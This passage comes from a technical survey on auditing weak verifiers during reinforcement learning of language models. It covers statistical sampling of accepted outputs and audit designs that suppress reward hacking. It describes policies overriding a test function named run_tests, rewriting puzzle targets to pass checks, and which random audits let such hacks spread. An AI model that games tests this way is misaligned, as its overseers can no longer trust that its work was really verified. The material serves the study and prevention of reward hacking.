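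The judges did much worse on programs by stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, each solved the MBPP tasks and judged their own accepted programs, scoring 0.617 and 0.639. Both scored about 0.59 when they judged each other's programs. Zhang found no evidence that either model was worse than the other at spotting errors in its own programs, but left the question open because a difference in the judges' abilities could hide such a weakness. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.75 on the same programs.

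One possible reason is that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to see. Another is that the labels were less accurate. They appear to come from the extra tests alone, without the adjudication that excused half of Qwen's failures. On 65 tasks, at least one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accepted programs failed the extra tests. On 47 of those tasks, every accepted program failed, which is what a faulty test would produce. If the tests were faulty, a judge that correctly accepted those programs would have been marked wrong.

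### What training on the weaker tests did

The first arm's reward was 8.37 points higher than the second's, but its models scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. Before running the experiment, Zhang set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, and five other ways of calculating it gave at most 1.07. Both arms also outscored the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a failure to learn does not explain the small difference between them.

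With only five runs per arm, the experiment could not reliably detect a loss between 0.2 and 1.5 points. For Llama, the results on the new MBPP tasks were too variable to rule out a loss of more than 1.5 points.

An average can hide worse performance on particular tasks, so Zhang looked separately at the 47 new tasks whose original tests were leaky. Qwen's second arm did 1.60 points better on them, but this analysis was exploratory, and five of the tasks accounted for 60% of the difference. DeepSeek-Coder's second arm did 1.39 points worse.

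The policy also did not learn to produce more of the programs that only the weaker tests accept. These programs made up 14.5% of Qwen's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang then trained new copies of the other two models for 800 steps and again found no increase in the share of such programs. This test was sensitive enough to detect a modest rise for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama it would more likely than not have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

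Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the models already made. To check this, Zhang took 11 tasks that kept producing rewarded failures and sampled the three untrained models on them. On nine of the tasks, the untrained models' programs that passed MBPP and failed MBPP+ gave the same characteristic output at least as often as such programs did after training. With the three models' samples pooled, this was true of seven tasks. But on at least five of the 11 tasks, Zhang blamed most of the failures on the tests or the time limit, so the recurring output on those tasks was mostly not a mistake.

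The way GRPO assigns rewards fits the same explanation. Correct and wrongly accepted programs in the same group get the same advantage, so training does not push the policy from one toward the other. When a group's only accepted programs were wrong, training did reinforce them alone, but they did not converge on a single solution. On the task with the most persistent failures, all 55 verified wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

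### Natural errors and errors a policy can trigger

These results apply to natural mistakes on short Python exercises, made by models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over 400 training steps, or 800 in the longer runs, so they do not show that weak tests are harmless elsewhere. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, false positives that the policy could learn to trigger held back or destroyed its accuracy, while a pattern of false positives that it could hardly exploit only delayed learning.

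The difference probably depends on how far a rewarded mistake carries over to other tasks. Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted the same word on every problem, so a policy that learned to use it could get the reward on all of them. A bug that gets past three tests for balanced brackets brings no reward on a task about capital letters. Zhang's models also had little chance to memorize such bugs individually. If the 32,000 programs are the full output of the five runs, each run covered about 800 groups, and each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times per run.

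Larger models, longer training or tasks that share a test script could all make a mistake easier to reuse. The audit before training would give limited warning of this because it samples only the untrained model. It predicted Zhang's results well because that model already produced the failures that were rewarded. If a new way of wrongly passing the tests emerges later in training, only an audit of outputs from that stage can detect it.

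## Sampling accepted outputs to estimate how many are wrong

Training usually produces far more accepted outputs than anyone can grade. In the first arm of Zhang's experiment, for example, the verifier rewarded about 18,800 programs over five short runs. An auditor can grade a random sample of the accepted outputs to estimate the false-accept share, the proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong.

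### Choosing the population

An estimate applies to a particular set of outputs, such as all those accepted between steps 300 and 400. The period matters because the policy changes as it trains. Suppose 2% of accepted outputs are wrong during the first nine-tenths of a run and 20% during the last tenth. If the verifier accepts outputs at a steady rate, the share for the whole run is 3.8%, which hides the late rise. An auditor who suspects the policy has begun to exploit the verifier should sample the last part of the run separately.

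To sample from a period of training, the developer needs a record of the outputs the verifier accepted during it. The developer can store every accepted output or have the training code save a random selection for the audit as outputs pass. If the policy produced the same program 50 times for a task, all 50 copies count because training rewarded each one, but a grader needs to read the program only once.

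### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every accepted output has the same chance of selection. The share of wrong outputs in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the false-accept share, meaning that estimates from many repeated samples would be right on average. The estimate from any one sample may be far off, so the auditor should also report an interval.

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when errors are rare. In the audit of mathematical counterexamples by Zouak and colleagues, 2 of 101 accepted answers were wrong. The formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though an error rate can't be negative. If all 101 answers had been right, the interval would have had zero width, wrongly implying that the estimate was certain.

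The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end, 0.24%, is the share of wrong answers at which an auditor would have a 2.5% chance of finding two or more in 101. Its upper end, 6.97%, is the share at which the chance of finding two or fewer is 2.5%. The audit is compatible with any share in this range, assuming the 101 answers were independent draws, and the interval covers only the test problems they came from.

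When an audit finds no errors, only the upper limit is of interest. If the true share is p, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Checks, all clean | Upper bound on the false-accept share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If an auditor checks a sample of accepted outputs and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share that are wrong is about 3 divided by the number of checks. Showing that at most 1% are wrong takes 299 checks with no errors, or 473 if the plan allows for one error. The auditor should fix the number of checks in advance, because continuing until the result looks good produces bounds that are wrong more than 5% of the time.

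Estimating the share of accepted outputs that are wrong takes more checks than showing that the share is small. If about 4% are wrong, estimating the share to within two percentage points takes roughly 370 checks, and estimating it to within one point takes four times as many. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026), a study of face recognition, cites a rule of thumb that an error rate should rest on at least 30 observed errors. At a share of 4%, that means about 750 checks.

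These figures assume the sample is a small part of the accepted outputs. If the verifier accepted only 400 outputs and the auditor checks 200 of them, the standard error is about 29% smaller than the usual formula gives, because only the unchecked half is still uncertain.

### Outputs that share a task

Outputs for the same task tend to be right or wrong together, as in Zhang's adjudication, so checking a tenth output from one task adds little information beyond the first two.

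The formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to 2.18 effective votes also applies here. If an auditor checks n outputs, m from each task, and the correctness of two outputs to the same task has correlation ρ, then

effective checks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the auditor checks 200 outputs, eight from each of 25 tasks, and the within-task correlation ρ is 0.5, the sample gives only about as much precision as 44 independent checks. Taking one output from each of 200 tasks would avoid this loss.

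In one face-recognition benchmark, Dai and colleagues found that 15.6 million comparisons between different people gave about as much information as 2.7 million independent ones, because the same 3,531 people appeared repeatedly. The reduction was proportionally larger in Zhang's adjudication. Its 2,821 clustered judgements gave an interval for the share of verified wrong programs about as wide as 66 independent judgements would have given.

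Clustering also weakens the evidence from a sample in which auditors find no errors. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn benchmark problems into small programs. Each program generates new versions of one problem, with different numbers or wording, and computes their answers. Six auditors with doctoral-level training solved 220 of these problems without seeing the code, and all their answers matched the programs' answers. Eleven of the 220 restated the original problem, leaving 209 new variants.

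If the checks are independent, finding no errors in 209 of them puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 1.4%. But the 209 variants came from only 149 families, and all the variants in a family take their answers from the same program, so an error in that program could make them all wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore also counted each family once, which raises the bound to 2.0%. The increase is small because no family supplied more than two variants. If the 209 variants had come from 20 families, counting each family once would have raised the bound to 14%.

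This audit covered benchmark problems rather than outputs of a policy, and its clean result did not hold for other problems from the same system. When the model made the problems harder, there was no original answer to compare against. Experts then accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 problems at the first review, although all of them had passed the automatic checks. The other 24.6% included problems with ambiguous wording and answer programs that mishandled boundary cases. An auditor should likewise not extend a bound from one kind of task to a kind the sample did not cover.

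### Counting by output or by task

An auditor who picks tasks at random and checks one accepted output from each estimates a different error rate from one who picks accepted outputs at random. Suppose a training period covers 100 tasks with eight outputs each. On each of 90 easy tasks, the verifier accepts seven outputs, and 1% of those are wrong. On each of the 10 hard tasks, it accepts one output, which is wrong half the time. On average, 11.3 of the 640 accepted outputs are wrong, so picking outputs at random gives an average estimate of 1.8%. Picking tasks first gives an average of 5.9%, because every task counts equally.

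Counting by output gives the false-accept share, which is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. Counting by task describes how the verifier performs on a typical task, and is more useful for deciding which test suites to repair. In Zhang's study, counting by output gave 47.57% and counting by task gave 80.8%. Auditors who sample by task can still estimate the false-accept share by weighting each task by its number of accepted outputs.

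Neither count necessarily reflects how much training reinforces the errors. With GRPO, a lone accepted output in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, and seven accepted outputs have an advantage of 0.38 each, which also totals 2.65. Weighting the outputs in this example by advantage therefore gives 5.9%, the same as counting by task. When the verifier accepts all eight outputs, their advantages are zero, so training does not reinforce any errors among them. A report should state which weighting it uses.

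### Checking suspicious outputs more often

When errors are rare, most of the outputs checked in a simple random sample are correct. Stratified sampling divides the accepted outputs into groups, called strata, and samples each group at its own rate. The groups can be based on a monitor that flags odd-looking code, a measure of how easily wrong outputs pass each task's tests, or the policy's stated confidence.

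Suppose that a monitor divides 10,000 accepted outputs into 9,000 ordinary ones, of which 1% are wrong, and 1,000 suspicious ones, of which 30% are wrong. In total, 90 + 300 = 390 are wrong, so the false-accept share is 3.9%. The auditor knows the sizes of the groups but not their error rates. After sampling both, the auditor combines the results according to size:

estimate = 0.9 × share wrong in the ordinary sample + 0.1 × share wrong in the suspicious sample

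The estimate is unbiased even if the monitor's flags are inaccurate, because the sampling within each group is random. A useless monitor would just not make the estimate any more precise.

The number of checks in each group determines the standard error. Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey statistics, minimizes it by making the number of checks proportional to the group's weight times the standard deviation of correctness within the group:

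- ordinary: 0.9 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0895
- suspicious: 0.1 × √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.0458

With 200 checks, this gives 132 to the ordinary group and 68 to the suspicious one.

| Design, 200 checks | Ordinary | Suspicious | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 180 | about 20 | 1.37 points |
| Proportional to group size | 180 | 20 | 1.22 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 1.01 points |
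| Neyman | 132 | 68 | 0.96 points |

A simple random sample would need about 409 checks to match the Neyman design. The ordinary group still gets most of the checks because it is so large that even a small change in its error rate affects the overall share of wrong outputs. If checking 132 ordinary outputs turned up no errors, that group's error rate could still be as high as 2.2%, which would add 2 percentage points to the overall share.

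The best allocation depends on how the groups differ. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.54% of which were right. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of checks, 2.46 points when allocation was proportional to group size, and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying. Most of the answers fell into one or two confidence levels, so equal allocation put too many checks in the tiny groups.

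Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is meant to estimate. Choi and colleagues used the true rates, which they knew from the benchmark's answer key, as a standard for comparison. A real auditor can begin with a pilot sample, as in Choi and colleagues' two-stage method, which checks ten outputs from each group, estimates the error rates and allocates the remaining checks accordingly. The method adds half an error and half a correct output to each group's pilot count, because a group with no errors in the pilot would otherwise appear to need no further checks.

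If the pilot in the earlier example finds no errors among ten ordinary outputs and three among ten suspicious ones, the adjusted rates are 4.5% and 31.8%. The method then assigns 144 of the remaining 180 checks to the ordinary group and 36 to the suspicious one. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with the ideal 0.96 and 1.37 for a simple random sample.

Simply pooling the pilot with the later checks tends to make the estimated error rate too low. A group that happens to have no errors in the pilot gets fewer later checks, so its pilot results carry more weight in its average. Choi and colleagues avoid this by using the pilot results only for the pilot outputs themselves and estimating the error rate among all the other outputs from the later checks.

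### Weighting by audit probability

Stratified sampling is a special case of a more general method. The audit probability is the known chance that a given accepted output enters the audit, and it can differ from one output to the next. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator counts each wrong output that the audit finds as 1 divided by its audit probability:

estimated number wrong = sum of (1 / audit probability) over the wrong outputs found

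In the Neyman design, an ordinary output is audited with probability 132/9,000, so each wrong one found counts as about 68. A suspicious output is audited with probability 68/1,000, so each wrong one counts as about 15. If the auditor finds 1 wrong ordinary output and 20 wrong suspicious ones, the estimate is 68 + 294 = 362 wrong outputs, or 3.6% of the 10,000. Dividing the 21 errors by the 200 checks would give 10.5%, nearly three times the true share. The estimate is sensitive to errors among the ordinary outputs, since finding one more would raise it to 4.3%.

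The method fails if some outputs have no chance of selection. If the auditor uses all 200 checks on suspicious outputs, they will find about 60 errors, compared with about 8 in a simple random sample. This is the better choice for someone who wants examples of what the verifier misses, but it gives an error rate of 30% when the true share is 3.9%. Knowing the group sizes doesn't fix this, because the suspicious group contributes about 300 wrong outputs while the 9,000 unexamined ones could contain anywhere from none to 9,000. The false-accept share could be anything from 3% to 93%.

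An auditor can get both kinds of information by giving every ordinary output a small probability of being audited. The training program should record that probability when it selects an output. If a grader instead picks outputs that look odd, nobody knows the probability of selection, and no later weighting can correct for how the outputs were chosen.

Cai and colleagues used this estimator for the opposite error, correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. During training on mathematics, they sent each rejected answer to a small model judge with a probability of 0.1, and divided the number of rejections the judge overturned by 0.1. For example, if the checker rejects 600 answers and accepts 400, and the judge overturns 9 of the roughly 60 rejections it sees, the estimate is 90 wrongly rejected answers. The estimated false-negative rate is then 90 / (90 + 400), or 18%.

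A single training step gives a noisy estimate, so the researchers averaged over recent steps, giving the previous average 90% of the weight. Their calculation treats every accepted answer as correct, which makes the false-negative rate too low if the checker also accepts wrong ones. The estimate also includes the judge's errors, since no person checked its verdicts. Sampling accepted outputs in the same way would estimate the false-accept share. The same weights can correct the rewards used in training.

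### Adding a model judge to human checks

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many possibly biased predictions, such as a model judge's verdicts, with a few trusted labels. The judge assesses a large sample, and graders and the judge both assess a small one. The small sample shows how far the judge overstates or understates the error rate, and the auditor subtracts that difference:

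estimate = judge's rate in the large sample − (judge's rate − graders' rate in the small sample)

Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. The method requires no assumption about how accurate the judge is, but the judge must be independent of the graded sample. An auditor who adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with the graders on the graded outputs will underestimate its errors elsewhere.

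Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 accepted outputs as wrong. Graders and the judge also assess another 300:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Graders: wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Graders: right | 15 | 261 |

The judge flags 33 of the 300 outputs (11%), while the graders find 24 wrong (8%). Subtracting this 3-point difference from the judge's 12% rate on the other 10,000 outputs gives a corrected estimate of 9%. The judge agreed with the graders on 93% of the 300 outputs, but using it barely reduced the standard error, from 1.57 points for the graders' results alone to 1.55.

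The calculation relies too heavily on the judge. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1, which gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. The best weight in this example, about 0.51, gives an estimate of 8.5% with a standard error of 1.26 points. Graders alone would need about 464 checks to match that standard error.

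How much the judge helps depends on its correlation with the graders. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by about R², the squared correlation between predictions and labels. R² is 0.36 here, so the auditor needs about 36% fewer labels. With the best weight, a poor judge would in principle not make the estimate less precise, but the auditor has to estimate that weight from the same few labels. Choi and colleagues cite studies in which estimating the weight added substantial uncertainty.

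### A limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The limit holds for any unbiased way of combining the judge's verdicts with a random sample of true labels, however many outputs the judge grades.

To see why, suppose that 4% of accepted outputs are wrong and that 4% of the judge's verdicts are also wrong. If the judge catches every wrong output, all its mistakes are false alarms, so it correctly flags 4% of outputs and wrongly flags another 4%. If it catches only half of them, misses account for half its mistakes, so it correctly flags 2% of outputs and wrongly flags another 2%. Half of its flags are false in both cases. With unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is as informative as 1.92 labels without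 the judge in the first case and 1.30 in the second.

This limit will often apply to audits of accepted outputs, because the verifier has already removed many wrong outputs and the policy's accuracy among the rest can be very high. If 96% of accepted outputs are right, the limit applies unless the judge is right more than 96% of the time. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in labels rarely exceeded a factor of two, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

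They also show that a judge can agree with the truth at a high rate and still give a biased estimate. In this example, a judge that passes every output agrees with the truth 96% of the time, but it puts the share of false accepts at zero when the true share is 4%. Comparisons between models can also fail. Suppose that several yes-or-no classifiers are right wherever the judge is right, and on some further questions too. Ranking them by agreement with the judge then reverses the correct order. An auditor who tracks an improving policy with an uncorrected judge could similarly mistake progress for decline.

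The limit assumes that graders label a simple random sample. Using the judge to choose what they label can save more labels. The monitor in the stratified example was a poor judge. It flagged 700 correct outputs and missed 90 wrong ones, an error rate of 7.9%, twice the policy's own. Using its flags in the weighted calculation with 200 random checks gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. Using the flags to choose which 200 outputs to check gives 0.96 points, so each check is worth slightly more than two random checks made without the flags.

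### Correcting for known error rates

Another way to use a judge is to measure its error rates and work backwards from the share of outputs it flags. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags. Then

share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

To estimate the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, subtract the judge's false-alarm rate from the share it flags, then divide by its Youden index, which is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. If the judge flags 10% of accepted outputs, detects 70% of wrong ones and raises false alarms on 7% of right ones, the corrected share is 3/63, or 4.8%. If the false-alarm rate is actually 9%, the share is 1/61, or 1.6%. When most outputs are right, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result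 severalfold.

Choi and colleagues tested whether this approach reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models judged one another's answers, making 56 pairs on each of two benchmarks. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit with the same precision on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The largest reduction, about 31%, came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit.

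Even those results depend on conditions that favour the judge: unlimited judge verdicts and a ready supply of answers that people have already marked right or wrong. An auditor of accepted outputs has to find the wrong ones first. At a false-accept share of 3.9%, finding 50 takes nearly 1,300 random checks, which would already give a good direct estimate. The weighted method avoids this problem because it uses the graders' results directly and can give the judge little weight.

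The correction is also useful for the audit, since graders and held-out tests make mistakes too. In the earlier example, the held-out suite caught 60% of wrong programs and failed 3% of correct ones, and 8.7% of the accepted programs failed it. The formula gives (8.7 − 3) / (60 − 3) = 10%, the true share of accepted programs that were wrong.

Graders who catch 80% of wrong outputs but reject 2% of right ones would report that 5.0% of accepted outputs are wrong when 3.9% are. Checking more outputs would bring the estimate closer to 5.0%, not to 3.9%. To correct it, the auditor needs the graders' error rates on outputs whose correctness has been established more carefully, such as through adjudication, and has to assume that the graders do equally well on the audited outputs. Uncertainty about those rates also makes the corrected estimate uncertain. If the graders actually reject 3% of right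 outputs, the same reported 5.0% would mean that only 2.6% of accepted outputs are wrong.

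## Using audits during training

If an audit only measures errors, the verifier keeps rewarding wrong outputs during training. A developer can also run a strong verifier before each update and lower the reward of every error it catches. A strong verifier is more reliable but usually takes more resources to run. A developer without the resources to check every accepted output has to decide which ones to check and what reward to give the errors caught.

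The obvious defaults are to audit randomly chosen outputs and to give a confirmed hack the same reward as any other failure. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a training setup for coding agents in which a confirmed hack counts as a failure and gets a reward of zero. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both defaults on small models in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and found that either one can let hacking spread.

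### Two environments with a loophole

Li and colleagues worked in two environments where a model can cheat and a program can detect it. In the LeetCode environment, which they took from earlier work, the model solves a programming problem and the verifier calls a function named run_tests to check the answer. If the answer defines its own run_tests, the verifier runs that version. The strong verifier always runs the problem's real tests, and a hack is an answer that passes only its own tests.

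*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds the other environment around an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine given numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. It writes two files, one with the puzzle and its solution and one with the test. It can therefore pass by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by making the test always succeed. The strong verifier checks the expression against the original numbers and target, which takes almost no compute. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly against the weak test, only two learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually cheated on about 60% of the puzzles, always by changing the target.

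Li and colleagues trained this model on Countdown-Code, with eight outputs for each of 32 puzzles per step. On LeetCode they trained Qwen3-4B, with 16 outputs for each of 16 problems. They started every run from a model that had already developed hacking in about a quarter of its outputs, then trained it for 40 steps with one of the audit methods.

### Where a hack gains most

As in the earlier examples, GRPO reinforces a hack more strongly when fewer outputs in its group pass. If the verifier accepts k of the K outputs in a group and gives all the others the same lower reward, each accepted output has

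advantage = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

The formula uses the standard deviation with K − 1 in the denominator, so a lone accepted output in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.47, rather than the 2.65 in earlier examples. In a group of 16, a lone accepted output has an advantage of 3.75, but if 12 are accepted, each has an advantage of 0.56. A hack on a problem that the policy rarely passes therefore gets almost seven times as much reinforcement as one on a problem that it usually passes, although both take the same effort to check.

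Li and colleagues therefore check the groups with the fewest accepted outputs first, a method they call low-pass budgeted audits. They check every accepted output in each group until they reach a set fraction of all the accepted outputs in the batch. Suppose seven groups have 1, 2, 4, 5, 12, 14 and 16 accepted outputs, 54 in all, and the budget is one third, or 18 checks. The first four groups use 12 checks. The next group needs 12 more, but only six remain, so they check the whole group with a probability of one half. This uses 18 checks on average.

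Accepted outputs in low-pass groups are also more often wrong. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55 to 63% of checks in those groups found a hack, compared with 44 to 46% in randomly chosen groups.

### What a caught hack should earn

Suppose a LeetCode group contains four hacks and 12 honest failures. The verifier gives 3.5 points to an accepted program and 0.5 to one that compiles but fails. The table shows what happens if the strong verifier catches all four hacks.

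| | Reward for a hack | Group mean | Hack minus mean | Failure minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3.5 | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Caught, with the failure reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught, with the reflected reward | −2.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

If the caught hacks get the failure reward, all 16 outputs have the same score and the group has no effect on training. The hacks therefore become no less likely, and those in unchecked groups are still reinforced. Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing. This reflected reward is as far below b as a is above it, so it reverses every advantage in the group. Training on the group then makes hacks less likely and honest failures more likely, but the policy has to learn correct solutions from other groups.

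The failure reward does discourage hacks when the group also contains correct outputs. If four of the 12 failures had been correct instead, the mean after the audit would be 1.25 and each hack would score 0.75 below it. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* describes a coding-agent setup that trains only on groups that still contain both successes and failures, which excludes any group whose only passes were confirmed hacks.

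In an all-wrong group, giving caught hacks any reward below b makes their advantages negative. The exact size of the reward is then unimportant, because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. In one LeetCode run, a reward of −0.25 for caught hacks also suppressed hacking. A reward between a and b, such as half marks for a suspected hack, still leaves the hacks above the mean.

If the developer checks groups at random, the reflected reward isn't enough on its own to discourage hacking. When the developer audits an all-wrong group with probability p, its hacks gain with probability 1 − p and lose the same amount with probability p, so their average advantage is 1 − 2p times what it would be without audits. If the developer audits a third of these groups, a third of the original push towards hacking remains. The average advantage becomes negative only when p exceeds one half.

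In the example with seven groups, suppose that all 54 accepted outputs are wrong. Without an audit, their advantages add up to 34.6. Auditing each group with a probability of one third takes 18 checks on average and lowers the expected total to 11.5. Using 18 checks on the groups with the fewest passes instead lowers the total to −17.6.

Li and colleagues prove that this order gives the lowest expected total among methods that check whole groups, choose them only by the number of accepted outputs, and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that a check does not become more valuable as the number of accepted outputs rises. This assumption could fail if hacks were concentrated on problems the policy usually passes. On recorded batches from both environments, the order was optimal in 123 of 144 comparisons and very nearly optimal in the others.

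### Results on hacking

In the LeetCode runs, low-pass audits brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps. The table shows hacking as a share of all outputs in the last ten steps. Ranges cover several runs, and single figures come from one run.

| Outputs checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hacking | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| One third, single outputs at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 |
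| One third, whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| One third, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| 8 random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| 8 groups with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| 8 groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All accepted outputs | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | 5,161 in one run |

Low-pass and random audits both had a budget of one third of accepted outputs, but low-pass audits used about half as many checks. When hacking falls, fewer outputs are accepted, so there are fewer to check. Random audits let hacking spread and so had to check more.

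Targeting the groups with the fewest accepted outputs worked only with the reflected reward. With the failure reward, hacking spread to easier problems, and the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 accepted outputs rose from about half to over 80%. The targeted groups then contained no more hacks than groups chosen at random. Checking every accepted output ended hacking in all three runs with the reflected reward, but even that did not reliably end it with the failure reward.

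The difference carried over to new problems. Models trained with random group audits hacked in 49 to 62% of their answers to held-out LeetCode problems, compared with at most 0.3% for models trained with low-pass audits. The two groups did not differ detectably in accuracy. In Countdown-Code, a single run with random group audits ended with a hacking rate of 50.1%, compared with 0.08% for low-pass audits. It also solved 5.3 percentage points fewer of the held-out puzzles.

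### How small the budget can be

Low-pass audits with a budget of 20% of accepted outputs still kept hacking on LeetCode to at most 0.27%. At 10%, hacking reached 40.2% and 45.0% in two runs, because the few corrected groups could not outweigh the unchecked hacks. A much heavier penalty of −11.5 suppressed hacking for about 15 steps, but then hacking returned. Multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 suppressed hacking in one run.

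The necessary budget also seems to depend on how early the audits start. In a pilot that started from step 120 of the original run instead of step 80, low-pass audits at 20% left hacking at 31.25%. Li and colleagues designed that pilot to test a more flexible rule, which could check part of a group. The rule had looked better in simulation but ended with more hacking, 47.81%.

A developer can partly predict whether a budget will be enough. Li and colleagues had the starting model answer about 1,000 prompts, applied an audit method to the answers and added up the advantages of the hacks. They predicted that training would suppress hacking if the total was negative, and that hacking would persist if it was positive. These predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance. However, the results for the flexible rule showed that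 the size of the total did not indicate which method would work best. Li and colleagues didn't compare their predictions with a simpler rule of thumb.

Better selection of outputs to audit could save more checks. In one Countdown-Code run, an idealized method that already knew which outputs were hacks needed 648 checks to match low-pass audits that used 1,403. No real auditor has this knowledge, but the result gives an idea of how much selection could improve.

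### Correct answers that keep the habit

An answer to a LeetCode problem can solve it and also define its own run_tests. The strong verifier passes the answer because the program is correct, so training reinforces all of it, including the part that replaces the tests. Under random group audits, 84 to 95% of answers in the last ten steps defined their own run_tests, including almost all the correct ones, compared with fewer than 0.4% under low-pass audits.

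The habit of replacing the tests leads to more hacking on harder problems. On held-out problems that the starting model usually solved, the randomly audited models replaced the tests in 98.6% of their answers but hacked in only 1.9%, because their programs were nearly always right. On the hardest third, they replaced the tests about as often but hacked in 31.8%. An audit that used easy problems and counted only wrong outputs would have flagged few answers.

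The reward given to a caught hack also affects how often the model replaces the tests. When Li and colleagues checked every accepted output and gave caught hacks the failure reward, between 1.8% and 43.0% of answers late in training still replaced the tests. With the reflected reward, at most 0.12% did. The strong verifier never penalized a correct answer for replacing the tests, so penalizing hacks alone was enough to nearly eliminate the behavior.

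### Weighting random audits

Random audits can also suppress hacking if the penalty for each caught hack makes up for the ones that escape. Inverse-probability weighting, the idea behind the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, sets the size of this penalty. If the developer checks each accepted output with probability p and wants hacks to earn c on average, then

reward for a caught hack = a + (c − a) / p

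In Countdown-Code, a is 1.2 and the reflected reward is −0.8. With an audit probability of 0.28, a hack gets −5.94 if it is caught and 1.2 otherwise, which averages −0.8. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the group mean, the average update is the same as if the developer had checked everything.

GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation breaks this equality. Suppose a group has four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack. Its reward of −5.94 greatly increases the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the effect of the penalty. The caught hack gets an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught hacks still get +0.59 each. A full audit would have given all four −0.94. A larger penalty hardly helps, because no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.47. Over the possible outcomes of the audit, the hacks' advantages average slightly more than zero,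 so training no longer discourages them.

Single runs on Countdown-Code showed the same problem. The weighted penalty reduced hacking late in training to 0.82% of outputs without the division, but 19.06% of outputs were still hacks with it.

### Correcting advantages instead of rewards

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed a method that avoids this problem in a 2026 blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method checks whole groups at random and applies the weighting after the division. If q is the probability of auditing a group, the outputs in an audited group get

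corrected advantage = old advantage + (full-audit advantage − old advantage) / q

Outputs in other groups keep their old advantages. In the group of four hacks and four failures, each hack has an old advantage of +0.94 and a full-audit advantage of −0.94. If q is 0.28, an audit changes the hacks' advantage to −5.75. The hacks keep +0.94 in the other 72% of cases, so their average advantage is −0.94, the same as under a full audit.

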